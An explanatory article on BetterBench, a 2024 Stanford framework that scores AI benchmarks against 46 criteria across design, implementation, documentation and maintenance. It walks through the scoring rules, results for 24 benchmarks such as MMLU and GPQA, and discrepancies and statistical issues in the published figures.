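# BetterBench: scoring the quality of AI benchmarks

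## What BetterBench is and how its criteria were chosen

BetterBench is a framework for judging the quality of AI benchmarks, the shared tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Six researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published it in November 2024. Its main part is a list of 46 criteria for what benchmark developers should do, such as releasing the code that computes the scores or explaining what a score does and does not mean. The researchers graded 24 well-known benchmarks against the list and found large differences between them.

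### Benchmarks and the people who rely on them

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset or set of tasks, combined with a metric, that a community of researchers has adopted as a common way of comparing methods. The definition comes from earlier work by Deborah Raji and colleagues. A company's private test on its own data may also combine tasks with a metric, but Reuel, Hardy and colleagues designed their framework only for public benchmarks.

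GSM8K, one of the 24, is a set of school-level maths word problems. An invented example is "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 22. The metric is the share of problems on which the model's final number matches the reference answer, so a model that solves 900 problems out of 1,000 scores 90%. A BetterBench assessor checks things such as whether the developers explained why word problems are a fair sign of the ability they want to measure, and whether someone else can run the test and get the same 90%, but does not check whether answers like 22 are right.

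Model developers publish such scores when they launch a model. The announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all included results on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. The Claude 3 announcement also included results on GPQA, a newer set of graduate-level science questions. Buyers use the scores to choose a model, for example for a customer-service chatbot. Researchers use them to test whether a new training technique beats an old one and to decide which weaknesses to work on next. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues note in *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that governments use benchmarks too. The UK's AI Safety Institute included both MMLU and GPQA in its framework for evaluating language models, and the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks.

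A score can mislead all of these people, usually because of contamination, saturation or poor construct validity. Contamination means that a model's training data included the benchmark's test items. If the model trained on a web page containing the baker's problem, a correct answer may reflect memory rather than arithmetic. Saturation means that leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which has happened to some benchmarks within months of their release. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its developers say it measures. A high score on word problems is good evidence of skill at word problems, but it may not be good evidence of "mathematical reasoning".

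### Who made BetterBench, and what they claimed to add

Anka Reuel and Amelia Hardy contributed equally as lead authors. Their co-authors were Chandler Smith, Max Lamparth, Malcolm Hardy and Mykel Kochenderfer; all but Smith listed Stanford as their affiliation. They put the paper online on 20 November 2024. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it as a spotlight in its Datasets and Benchmarks Track, and the poster session was held in Vancouver on 12 December. The conference's poster page gives Reuel's surname as Reuel-Lamparth and omits Malcolm Hardy. The policy brief also appeared in December. The project's website, BetterBench, hosts what the authors call a living repository of assessments, where developers can submit a benchmark or request a new assessment if they disagree with an earlier one.

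Researchers had already written extensively about how to document data. Data cards are a standard form for describing a dataset, and the FAIR principles hold that digital data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Reuel and colleagues accept this work but find it too narrow for benchmarks, which also include software and a method of evaluation. Other researchers had pointed out that many benchmarks are close to saturation, that many test only a narrow range of things, and that practitioners read too much into the results. Reuel and colleagues object that the studies closest to theirs identify shortcomings in limited contexts but don't give developers a tool for fixing them.

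BetterBench claims to present the first structured assessment of benchmark quality that covers both foundation models (large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as language models) and other systems, such as game-playing agents. It also claims the first comparison of widely used benchmarks on that basis. Many of the individual practices were already in print, as its citations show. Its new contribution was to gather them in one list with rules for awarding points and apply that list to a common set of benchmarks.

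### A definition of quality without validity

Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark high-quality if it is interpretable, clear about its intended purpose and scope, and usable. Their definition does not require a benchmark to measure what its developers say it measures.

Suppose the developers of a word-problem test define mathematical reasoning carefully, explain why they think word problems capture it, publish tidy code and answer users' questions. Their benchmark could meet BetterBench's definition of quality even if models passed it mainly by recognising familiar phrasings. BetterBench states that judging construct validity would presumably take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. It places that analysis outside the scope of its framework, which it describes as a blueprint for minimum quality assurance.

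### Lessons from other fields

Reuel and colleagues began by reviewing published advice on benchmarking, much of it from outside AI. Some came from environmental science, where a benchmark is something like a guideline for water or sediment quality. In *Environmental quality benchmarks*, Chapman (2018) treats such guidelines as one line of evidence, useful but imperfect, and warns against reading them as absolute thresholds or using them alone for a final decision. Reuel and colleagues report Chapman as holding that benchmarks should never be the basis of final decisions, which is a stronger claim because it omits the word "alone". They included the advice in the framework as a criterion that developers describe how people should and should not use a score.

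More advice came from bioinformatics, where researchers compare programs that, for example, line up related protein sequences. Their literature recommends fitting the benchmark to its intended application, updating it so that developers cannot tune their programs to it, and keeping the programs under test out of the process that produces the reference answers. This advice carries over easily to AI. Another paper from the field recommends a large test set, which makes it easier to tell real differences between methods from chance. Researchers in several fields also agree that a benchmark that runs on a computer needs public data and scripts, because nobody can reproduce the results without them.

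Of these lessons, the call for public data and scripts became several criteria, but the advice on validity had less influence. No criterion covers regular updates to the test items, adequate test set size, or the independence of reference answers from the systems under test. The closest is a criterion on reporting statistical significance.

### The interviews

The authors also used the review to identify five groups with a stake in benchmarks: benchmark developers, model developers, model users, AI researchers, and regulators together with standard-setting bodies. They then interviewed more than 20 people from these groups to learn what each group wants from benchmarks and how it would use an assessment of benchmark quality. For example, a model user with two relevant benchmarks might want to know which result deserves more weight. A regulator might accept only benchmarks above a certain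 BetterBench score as proof that a model complies with the rules.

The interviews were unstructured, with no formal instructions, and the interviewees were unpaid volunteers. At some point in each interview, Reuel and colleagues showed the interviewee the criteria and asked for feedback. This is a sensible way to improve a draft, but it is weaker evidence of agreement, because people may accept items on a finished-looking list that they would never have raised themselves. Reuel and colleagues do not report how many people they interviewed in each group or how they decided that a consensus existed. Their description of the criteria as "derived from expert interviews" is therefore best read as meaning that experts commented on the list and helped to shape it.

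Reuel and colleagues later took the draft back to members of every group and revised it again. A flow diagram in the proceedings version shows three rounds of revision before scoring began and further changes to the criteria during scoring.

### Five lifecycle stages

During the interviews the authors also worked out a model of a benchmark's life in five stages, which gives the framework its structure.

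In the design stage, developers decide what the benchmark is for and choose the tasks, data and metric. During implementation, they collect and process the data, have people label it where necessary, and write the scripts that measure a model's performance. Documentation lets other people use the benchmark and interpret its scores, and ranges from a quick-start guide to a statement of limitations. Maintenance starts after release, when developers fix bugs, respond to feedback and check whether the test is still relevant. Retirement comes when models have saturated the benchmark, when the task no longer matters or when something better has appeared. The developers should then archive the data and code, tell users what to move to, and mark the benchmark as retired wherever its results appear.

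The stages overlap. For example, BetterBench counts a warning about harmful content as implementation, though the warning is a sentence in a paper and could as easily count as documentation.

### Which practices the authors scored

BetterBench derived candidate criteria from what developers need to do at each stage and sorted them into three classes. All 46 criteria in the assessment come from one class, practices that are under the benchmark developer's control and that BetterBench's authors and interviewees agreed were good. An assessor grades each criterion on a four-step scale from 0 to 15.

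BetterBench does not score practices that developers control but whose merit depends on the context, or which an outsider would struggle to verify. It discusses these as design considerations instead. One is the choice between a static benchmark, whose items stay the same, and a dynamic one, whose items change. Changing the items helps against contamination and saturation, but it makes results harder to compare, and it is easier for arithmetic than for most other tasks. Another is whether to test broad knowledge or performance in a specific domain. A third is the positionality statement, a custom from the social sciences in which researchers describe how their background may have influenced their work. BetterBench leaves this one unscored also to avoid pressing developers to disclose sensitive personal information.

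Another class covers problems that benchmark developers cannot solve alone or that need more research. It includes saturation, which depends on how fast models improve, and the lack of a standard for reporting results, which lets model developers choose which scores to publish without giving a reason. Construct validity also belongs to this class, consistent with its absence from the definition of quality.

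Benchmark developers can only partly control contamination. They can put a canary string, a unique marker, into their test files so that anyone assembling training data can find those files and filter them out, but they cannot make anyone do so. BetterBench therefore gives points for including the canary string, and a benchmark can earn them even if many models have trained on its questions.

The retirement stage has no criteria, even though the developer controls it. Reuel and colleagues explain that they cannot assess the retirement of a benchmark that is still active. Most of the benchmarks they looked at were still in use in 2024 and, in their judgement, not saturated, and they could not predict whether the developers would eventually retire them properly. They offer good practice for this stage only as advice.

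### Forty criteria or forty-six

Anyone who looks the framework up will meet two sets of numbers. In the abstract on the conference's proceedings page, Reuel and colleagues refer to 40 best practices and 25 benchmarks. In the paper itself the figures are 46 and 24. The difference also runs through the paper's own lists, as a count by lifecycle stage makes plain:

| Stage | Printed checklist | Appendix with scoring rules | Policy brief |
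|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Implementation | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Documentation | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 46 | 47 |

Benchmark developers fill in the checklist, a yes/no form, while assessors award points using the rules in the appendix. The checklist puts the reporting of statistical significance under implementation, but the appendix puts it under documentation. The appendix also has six other documentation criteria with no separate counterpart in the checklist: a persistent identifier for the dataset, standardised metadata, data preprocessing, data annotation, data representativeness, and the use of a standard format such as data cards.

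All six criteria are about documenting data, and they are close to the older work on data cards and the FAIR principles. The most likely explanation is that they were added late and never carried over into the checklist or the proceedings abstract. This is an inference, as BetterBench does not comment on the difference, but it fits the flow diagram, which includes a step for rescoring benchmarks after new criteria were added. The diagram still shows 25 benchmarks, while the paper names only 24, 16 for foundation models and 8 for other systems. It is unclear whether a twenty-fifth was dropped, and if so, which one.

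In the policy brief, Reuel and colleagues give the total number of criteria as 46, but their figures for the stages add up to 47, probably because they counted statistical significance under both implementation and documentation.

The appendix is the list to use in practice, since only it includes the scoring rules. A developer who works only from the printed checklist will miss six criteria on which an assessor may later grade the benchmark. The paper's self-assessment, which applies the 40-item checklist to BetterBench itself, omits the same six criteria.

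## How to score a benchmark, step by step

An assessor needs the 46 scoring rules in the BetterBench appendix and everything the benchmark's developers have published about it: the paper, the official website and the code repository, usually on GitHub. Material from anyone else doesn't count, so if an outside group repairs a benchmark's broken code and publishes its own version, the fix doesn't raise the original benchmark's score. Reuel and colleagues reviewed all these sources manually because they follow no standard structure.

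### Two reviewers, one agreed score

At least two reviewers separately review the material and score every criterion that applies. They then discuss any scores that differ and agree on a final score. If they can't agree, a third reviewer decides, though this never happened with the 24 benchmarks. Before scoring began, three of the authors independently scored the same benchmark to find rules that people interpreted differently, then clarified those rules. A new team would benefit from repeating this exercise, since several rules are still open to interpretation.

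Each criterion gets one of these scores:

- 0 if the developers neither mention the practice nor follow it
- 5 if they acknowledge it but don't follow it
- 10 if they partly follow it
- 15 if they fully follow it
- n/a if the criterion is irrelevant to the benchmark, in which case it drops out of the average

Reuel and colleagues preferred fixed steps to a continuous scale because steps separate absent, partial and complete work more clearly. They preferred numbers to letter grades because numbers allow quantitative analysis. They also argue that 0/5/10/15 allows finer distinctions than 0/1/2/3. This is wrong because each number is five times its counterpart, so the benchmarks would rank in the same order. One drawback of having only four steps, which they acknowledge, is that a benchmark that barely meets a criterion and one that almost fully meets it both get 10.

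The rule for an individual criterion sometimes differs from the general scale, and the reviewer should then follow the criterion's rule. For peer review, for example, a paper still under review earns 5 points and a workshop paper earns 10. One rule seems to give developers less credit for doing more. Those who name the ability they are testing without defining it get 10 points, but if they also acknowledge that it needs a definition, they fit the description for 5 points too.

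### The 46 criteria

The tables below list the criteria in the same order as the appendix and give the condition for full marks on each. "Rules below" marks the five criteria that need more explanation.

**Design (14 criteria)**

| Criterion | For 15 points, the developers… |
|---|---|
| Tested capability | name it and define it |
| Link from capability to task | describe it for every task |
| Real-world value | explain fully why knowing about the capability is useful |
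| Use cases and user personas | describe both, with the cultural and geographic context |
| Domain experts | include one as co-author, or explain how they consulted outside experts and how this influenced the design |
| Domain literature | cite it throughout and explain how it informed the design |
| Interpretation of scores | describe how people should and should not use them |
| Choice of metric | explain it for every metric |
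| Metric floors and ceilings | give both for every metric |
| Human performance | state it and explain how they obtained it |
| Random performance | state what guessing would score on every task |
| Input sensitivity | rules below |
| Automatic evaluation | provide it and report how they validated it, with the results |
| Related benchmarks | explain what theirs adds to each one they mention |

**Implementation (10 criteria)**

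| Criterion | For 15 points, the developers… |
|---|---|
| Evaluation code | publish it for all metrics |
| Replication script | rules below |
| Evaluation data | give full access to the data, prompts or test environment, publicly or privately |
| Models behind an API (an online interface to a model) | support at least two APIs |
| Local models | supply user-friendly code for testing them |
| Unique identifier or encryption | rules below |
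| "Training on test set" task | include a comprehensive task for detecting whether a model trained on the benchmark |
| Sensitive or harmful content | state whether it occurs, for both the tasks and the expected output |
| Release requirements | set rules for users, such as not training on the test data |
| Build status | display whether the latest version of the code built successfully |

**Documentation (19 criteria)**

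| Criterion | For 15 points, the developers… |
|---|---|
| Requirements file | list all necessary software packages and versions |
| Quick-start guide | provide a step-by-step guide or demo |
| In-line code comments | explain all relevant code segments |
| Code documentation | describe the folders, files and functions |
| Task categories | define them and justify the selection |
| Normative assumptions | state the cultural context and values behind measures of, for example, politeness |
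| Limitations | discuss those of the design and those of its use |
| Construction process | report decisions, reasons and trade-offs at each stage |
| Persistent identifier | assign one, such as a DOI, to the paper, the dataset and its metadata |
| Standardised metadata | follow a standard such as Croissant, a format for machine-learning datasets |
| Data sources | cover collection, provenance, licences and consent |
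| Preprocessing | document every step, with reasons |
| Annotation | cover guidelines, annotators, quality control and agreement between annotators |
| Representativeness | analyse sampling, coverage and possible biases |
| Standard documentation format | complete a data card or equivalent |
| Evaluation metric | give the exact formula or process, with any parameters |
| Statistical significance | rules below |
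| Peer review | have the paper accepted by a journal or conference |
| Licence | specify it clearly in the repository or paper |

**Maintenance (3 criteria)**

| Criterion | For 15 points, the developers… |
|---|---|
| Yearly code check | rules below |
| Feedback channel | acknowledge and address all GitHub issues within three months, or have none open |
| Contact person | make the contact details easy to find |

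The appendix explains when to use n/a for only three criteria, all in the design stage. Human performance is n/a if no human could do the task, random performance is n/a if nobody could measure it, and user personas are n/a for systems that don't deal directly with people. For other criteria, the reviewer has to decide whether n/a applies from phrases such as "if applicable".

Reuel and colleagues call the rule for the feedback channel an imperfect proxy. A benchmark with no open issues may work well, or it may have too few users for anyone to have found its problems. They kept the rule because they considered maintenance too important to leave out. They also describe the three-month limit as arbitrary.

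### Five rules that need judgement

| Criterion | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | No mention | Mention of the issue, but no experiments | Some variations with the same meaning, but few details | Multiple variations, with details of their number and design |
| Replication script | No script | Mention of replicability, but no script | Script for some of the paper's results | Script for all of them |
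| Unique identifier or encryption | Neither | Mention of the contamination risk only | Present in some relevant files | Present in all relevant files and repositories |
| Statistical significance | No tests or variance | Mention of the need only | Bounds on the expected variation across training runs | Tests for at least one model, with variance bounds or another estimate of uncertainty; or a statement that the benchmark is perfectly deterministic |
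| Yearly code check | No update to the main files and no statement of a check | Updates to minor files only | Updates to the main files, but a failed build that nobody fixed | Updates to the main files and a successful build; or a dated statement of a check |

Input sensitivity is a model's tendency to respond differently when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. The earlier baker problem could also read "Each of 6 trays holds 12 rolls. The baker sells 50. How many remain?" The answer is still 22, and a model that solves only one version has probably not mastered the arithmetic. For image models, the variations might be blurred or cropped copies of a picture. The rule sets no minimum number of variations, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to score a benchmark with two phrasings per question.

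A replication script is easy to confuse with evaluation code. Evaluation code lets a user test a new model, while a replication script reproduces the numbers in the original paper. To make replication possible, the developers have to release the inputs, the models' outputs, the code, and settings such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). A repository can therefore score 15 for its evaluation code and 0 for replication.

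The unique identifier, or canary string, helps keep test items out of training data and can help benchmark developers find out later which models trained on their test. For full marks, it has to be in the main public evaluation code and in every public file of prompts or data. The alternative is to encrypt the test files and publish the key, so that an ordinary web crawler collects only unreadable text but anyone who wants to run the test can decrypt it. Compression alone is not enough because, as Alon Jacovi and colleagues warn in a passage quoted by Reuel and colleagues, some crawlers decompress files automatically.

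Statistical significance matters because a model's score may vary between runs of the same test. If one model gets 89%, 90% and 91% on three runs, a rival's single score of 90.5% is little evidence of which model is better. A benchmark earns full marks if its developers report this variation for at least one model, or if they state that the benchmark is perfectly deterministic, meaning that repeated runs always give the same result. Giving full marks for determinism is too generous. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 problems on every run, its score still has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, because a different 1,000 problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score.

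The yearly check addresses a common failure, in which a benchmark's code stops working because the software packages it depends on have changed. Developers can earn full marks without changing any code if they test it and record the date in the README, the repository's introductory file. Reuel and colleagues call this criterion "just a proxy" for checking that the code is usable, and the one-year limit "somewhat arbitrary". None of the four descriptions fits a repository with recent updates to its main files but no build status and no statement in the README, so a team should decide in advance how to score that case. It should also date its assessments, because a benchmark can fall from 15 to 0 on this criterion just because time has passed.

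### From points to scores

The reviewers average the points in each stage over the criteria that apply. The design average is the design score. The other three averages are combined in the usability score:

$$S_U = \frac{s_I n_I + s_{Do} n_{Do} + s_M n_M}{n_I + n_{Do} + n_M}$$

Here $S_U$ is the usability score; $s_I$, $s_{Do}$ and $s_M$ are the average scores for implementation, documentation and maintenance; and $n_I$, $n_{Do}$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of applicable criteria in those stages. Multiplying a stage's average by its number of criteria gives its total points, so the usability score is the total points from all three stages divided by the total number of applicable criteria. The checklist and the appendix put statistical significance in different stages, so the choice between them affects those two stage scores but not $S_U$.

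In a hypothetical benchmark, a program generates arithmetic word problems together with their answers. Nobody annotated the data, and arithmetic doesn't vary between cultures, so the reviewers mark the criteria on annotation and normative assumptions n/a. That leaves 17 documentation criteria.

| Stage | Applicable criteria | Points | Stage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |
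| Documentation | 17 | 170 | 10.0 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Usability | 30 | 270 | 9.0 |

If the reviewers had scored the two n/a criteria 0 instead, the same 270 points would have produced a score of 8.4. Using n/a generously can therefore raise a score noticeably.

Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark "reasonably good" in design or usability if its mean score there is 10 or more. They explain that such a benchmark at least partly meets all the criteria on average. The words "on average" matter because a benchmark that fully meets two thirds of the criteria and doesn't address the rest also scores 10. The hypothetical benchmark falls short on usability. If it has neither a replication script nor a canary string, fully adding both would add 30 points and raise its usability mean to exactly 10.

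The number of criteria in each stage also determines its weight. When all 32 criteria apply, documentation counts for 19/32 of the usability score (59%), implementation for 10/32 (31%) and maintenance for 3/32 (9%). These weights result from counting every criterion equally, not from a judgment about which stages matter most. Without the six data documentation criteria that are missing from the printed checklist, documentation would count for half the score.

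In principle, a benchmark could get full marks for documentation and maintenance, nothing at all for implementation, and still pass:

$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 19 \times 15 + 3 \times 15}{32} = \frac{330}{32} \approx 10.3$$

In practice this is very unlikely, because a benchmark without published code also scores 0 on the five criteria for a requirements file, a quick-start guide, in-line comments, code documentation and a yearly check that the code works. The total then falls to 255 points and the score to about 8.0.

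A less extreme but more concerning case is a benchmark whose developers publish their code and data but do nothing else under implementation. That stage scores only 3.0, but full marks elsewhere would still bring usability to 11.3, even though nobody could easily replicate the results or filter the test out of training data. Anyone who cares about either problem will need to check the implementation score and the individual criteria.

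### Filling in the checklist

Benchmark developers answer YES, NO or N/A to each item on the checklist and justify each answer, ideally while they are still building the benchmark. They don't have to award themselves points. According to the instructions on the BetterBench website, each justification should be about one sentence long and give the page number of the evidence. Developers may also quote their public materials and link to the source. The site has LaTeX and Google Docs templates.

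The form has no "partly" option, so a YES may correspond to 10 points or to 15. Developers can check each YES against the appendix to see how an assessor would score it.

Reuel and colleagues filled in the checklist for BetterBench itself, treating it as a benchmark for benchmarks. Of the 40 answers, 28 are YES and 12 are N/A. Many are straightforward. The answer on metric floors and ceilings is YES, with a quotation that gives 0 and 15 as the lowest and highest scores. The answer on evaluating models through an API is N/A, because BetterBench evaluates benchmarks, not models.

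Other answers are harder to defend. BetterBench marked its replication script N/A because the code would be released upon publication. But an unreleased script is still relevant, and under BetterBench's own rules it would score 0, or perhaps 5 for being mentioned. The paper also answered YES for the build status and the requirements file, although both were to come with the same future release. It marked peer review N/A because it was under submission, but the appendix awards 5 points for that. NeurIPS has since accepted the paper, so the answer would now be YES. The YES for normative assumptions has no justification.

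The completed checklist in *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) has similar problems. It covers AutoTune, a benchmark for methods that automatically adjust traffic simulations. Many of its justifications only cite a section of the paper, and one YES relies on code that the authors promise to release on publication. They use N/A more convincingly, for items that apply to AI benchmarks but not to traffic simulation. They answer YES on domain experts and explain that they consulted researchers and practitioners in academia, government and industry. Consultation alone earns only 10, so an assessor would still have to find out whether an author has a background in the field or how the advice influenced the design.

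Developers who want their benchmark in the public database send the completed checklist through the website's contact form. The database shows each benchmark's design and usability scores, an overall rating of one to three stars, and a score and explanation for each criterion. Developers can use the same form to request a correction, for example after improving their benchmark. It makes sense to name the criterion and link to the evidence, which they must have published themselves.

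## What the 24 assessed benchmarks scored

Reuel and colleagues prioritized widely used benchmarks, such as those developers had recently cited when launching a model. They chose 16 benchmarks for foundation models (FM) and 8 for other systems (non-FM). The table groups them by subject, whereas the paper lists them alphabetically.

| Type | Subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FM | Knowledge and reasoning | ARC Challenge (school science), BIG-bench (a large collection of varied tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (maths word problems), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation), MMLU (57 subjects), MMMU (college-level questions with images), WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) |
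| FM | Programming and agents | AgentBench (multi-step tasks), Codex HumanEval (short programs) |
| FM | Safety, bias and truthfulness | BBQ and BOLD (social bias), DecodingTrust (trustworthiness), Machiavelli (ethical conduct in text games), MLCommons AI Safety v0.5 (harmful responses), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) |
| Non-FM | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | ALE (Atari games), FinRL-Meta (financial trading), Procgen (computer-generated game levels), RL Unplugged (learning from recorded data), SafeBench (self-driving cars), Wordcraft (combining objects) |
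| Non-FM | Other | MedMNIST v2 (medical images), PDEBench (equations from physics) |

The 24 benchmarks are a selection of well-known ones, not a random sample, so their average scores are weak evidence about benchmarks in general. All the scores date from 2024.

### Good design, weak implementation

| Benchmarks | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 FM | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
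| 8 non-FM | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| All 24 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |

The average benchmark meets BetterBench's "reasonably good" threshold of 10 on design but scores only 8.7 on usability. Implementation is the weakest stage in both groups. One likely reason is that developers can meet most design criteria with a few sentences in a paper they have to write anyway, while scripts, API support and build checks require separate software work.

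Some of the published averages are inconsistent, but by no more than 0.1. The average for overall design is 10.7 in the paper's text and 10.8 in its table. The non-FM averages in Reuel and colleagues' policy brief, 11.1 for design and 7.4 for implementation, match those in another version of the paper.

Replication is the most serious gap. Only 3 of the 24 benchmarks had an easy-to-run script to reproduce all the results in their own papers. Another 4 had a script for some of the results, and 17 had none. The mean score for this criterion was 3.75 out of 15, which matches these counts if one of the 17 got 5 points for mentioning replicability and the other 16 got 0. Without a script, a user who gets a different result from the published one can't easily tell whose set-up is at fault.

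Fourteen benchmarks reported neither repeated evaluations of the same model nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. The mean score on this criterion was 5.62. If the criterion applied to all 24 benchmarks, at least three of the remaining ten must have earned only partial credit, because full marks for all ten would give a mean of 6.25.

Only 3 benchmarks displayed a build status, a feature that Reuel and colleagues describe as relatively unknown. Hardly any had standardised metadata, which is less surprising because the Croissant metadata format appeared only in 2024. Few had a canary string or encrypted test items, protections for which BetterBench cites GPQA and BIG-bench as pioneers.

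Reuel and colleagues argue that many improvements would be easy to make, even to old benchmarks, such as documenting code and naming a contact person. When all 32 usability criteria apply, raising one from 0 to 15 adds about 0.47 to the usability score, so three such fixes would lift an average benchmark from 8.7 to just over 10. But a contact address adds as many points as a replication script, even though only the script helps anyone check a result.

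### Why a three-point lead may be noise

Suppose model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 146. Their scores are 70% and 73%. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions that the developers could have asked, A's score has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to the choice of questions) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

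or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 64% to 76%, and B's score is well inside it. B's score has a similar error. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, and two equally good models would end up at least three points apart about half the time.

In practice both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question is more precise. If they differ on only 16 questions, with B alone correct on 11 and A alone correct on 5, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Even so, two equally good models would split 16 questions at least this unevenly about 21% of the time. A user needs each model's result on every question to do this calculation, which is one more reason for developers to publish the models' outputs.

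GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA, has only 198 questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model evaluations, puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around 2–3%.

Reuel and colleagues are more concerned with variation between reruns, which arises because language models' output is usually partly random. They recommend running each model several times, for example with different random seeds or sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), and reporting the mean and variance. If results vary little between runs of the same model but a lot between models, they conclude that the difference between models is real. If both kinds of variation are large, they call for statistical analysis.

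This advice is sound for rerun noise, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error in the example. Averaging ten runs cuts rerun noise by a factor of about three but leaves the 3.2 points of sampling error unchanged, because all ten runs use the same 200 questions. Using 800 questions would halve that error to 1.6 points. A user who sees very stable reruns can therefore be confident that B beats A on these particular questions, but needs more evidence to conclude that B is better at this kind of task.

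Prompts and scoring procedures can cause even larger differences. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang compared developers' published MMLU scores for 25 models with their own results, using prompts that were as uniform as possible. Seven models scored more than two points below their published results. The largest gap was 5 points, for Claude 2.1, and GPT-4 fell from 86.4% to 82.4%. Mai and Liang also point out that Google had compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, obtained with a special prompting method, with GPT-4's score under the ordinary method, which gave Gemini Ultra only 83.7%. Reruns or a larger test would not have exposed that problem, so users need the exact prompts and evaluation code.

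### MMLU against GPQA

MMLU is widely used but had the lowest score of the 24 assessed benchmarks. Its questions range from elementary mathematics to US history and law. GPQA's developers designed their science questions to be hard to answer even with a web search.

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models independently, experts with PhDs answer 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. The page applies these figures to the Diamond subset, but they must come from a larger set of GPQA questions. Diamond includes only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts answered correctly, so the non-experts can't have scored above 33.3% on it.

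| | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| "Weighted average" in the paper | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Usability score in the policy brief | 5.0 | 10.9 |

The only weighted average that the paper defines is the usability score, so at first sight the two rows contradict each other. They are compatible if the paper's figures are averages over all 46 criteria, including design. On that reading, and if every criterion applies, MMLU's design score would be

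$$\frac{46 \times 5.5 - 32 \times 5.0}{14} \approx 6.6$$

and GPQA's about 11.2. This fits the bar charts of the individual stages, where MMLU comes last in design and GPQA is slightly above the middle. MMLU is also last or joint last in documentation and maintenance, while GPQA is near the top in documentation, the stage that counts most towards usability.

The paper doesn't break down either total by criterion, and directs readers to the BetterBench database for that. The gap likely comes partly from how GPQA was developed. Its developers took measures against contamination, measured human performance and had experts check the questions, which gave them plenty to report under the criteria on domain experts and annotation. MMLU may also have lost points on maintenance because it dates from 2020, three years before GPQA. Its code had more time to become outdated, and its users had more time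 to raise issues that nobody answered. Errors in the test items would not have lowered either score directly.

Reuel and colleagues object that developers reported results on both benchmarks at the launches of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini without mentioning the benchmarks' limitations or difference in quality. The objection fits Claude 3 but can't apply to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, eight months before GPQA. They suggest that developers expect reviewers to want a wide range of results and leave readers to decide which ones matter, and they don't accuse anyone of intending to mislead. They also criticise the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect toolkit, as it stood in 2024, for treating the two benchmarks alike, because governments may base regulation on such evaluations.

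Despite its better score, GPQA is of little use for ranking the leading models in 2026. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard dated 1 September 2026 from Vals AI, an independent evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so only about one and a half questions separate first place from third. Vals AI has declared the benchmark saturated and stopped running it on new models.

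Artificial Analysis still lists GPQA, with GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%. It scores Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, while Vals AI scores the same model at 94.4%. This 0.9-point difference, which may come from different settings, is larger than the gap between Vals AI's first and third places.

Newer versions have partly replaced MMLU. Artificial Analysis lists MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question, and Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual one, but not the original. In July, however, RCpedia (2026), a Stanford guide for researchers, still gave MMLU as an example of a popular benchmark for comparing language models.

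### Checking the statistical claims

Reuel and colleagues also asked whether well-designed benchmarks tend to be more usable. They calculated Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two scores were unrelated. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

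| Benchmarks | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| FM | 0.730 | 0.001 |
| Non-FM | 0.477 | 0.279 |
| All 24 | 0.693 | < 0.001 |

BetterBench reports a significant correlation for the FM benchmarks and for all 24 together. In their policy brief, Reuel and colleagues refer to significant correlations "for FM and non-FM benchmarks". This is true of the two groups combined but not of each group separately, which is the more natural reading.

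The non-FM result does not rule out a relationship. With only eight benchmarks, r has to be above about 0.71 to reach significance, so even a correlation almost as strong as the one for FM benchmarks would not have been significant.

It is also possible that the calculation included only seven non-FM benchmarks. The p-value depends on r and on the number of benchmarks, n, through the statistic

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

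For r = 0.477, seven benchmarks give t ≈ 1.21 and p ≈ 0.279, which matches the published p-value. Eight would give t ≈ 1.33 and p ≈ 0.23. The paper doesn't mention leaving one out. The result isn't significant either way, but the figure is worth recalculating from the individual scores before reusing it.

Design and usability scores are strongly correlated for FM benchmarks, but probably partly because the criteria overlap. Developers get design points for explaining their choice of metric and documentation points for defining it exactly. The criteria on interpreting scores and on stating limitations overlap in a similar way, and a thorough paper will do well on all of these. The same reviewers also graded design and usability, so a good impression of one may have influenced their grading of the other. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better design makes a benchmark easier to use.

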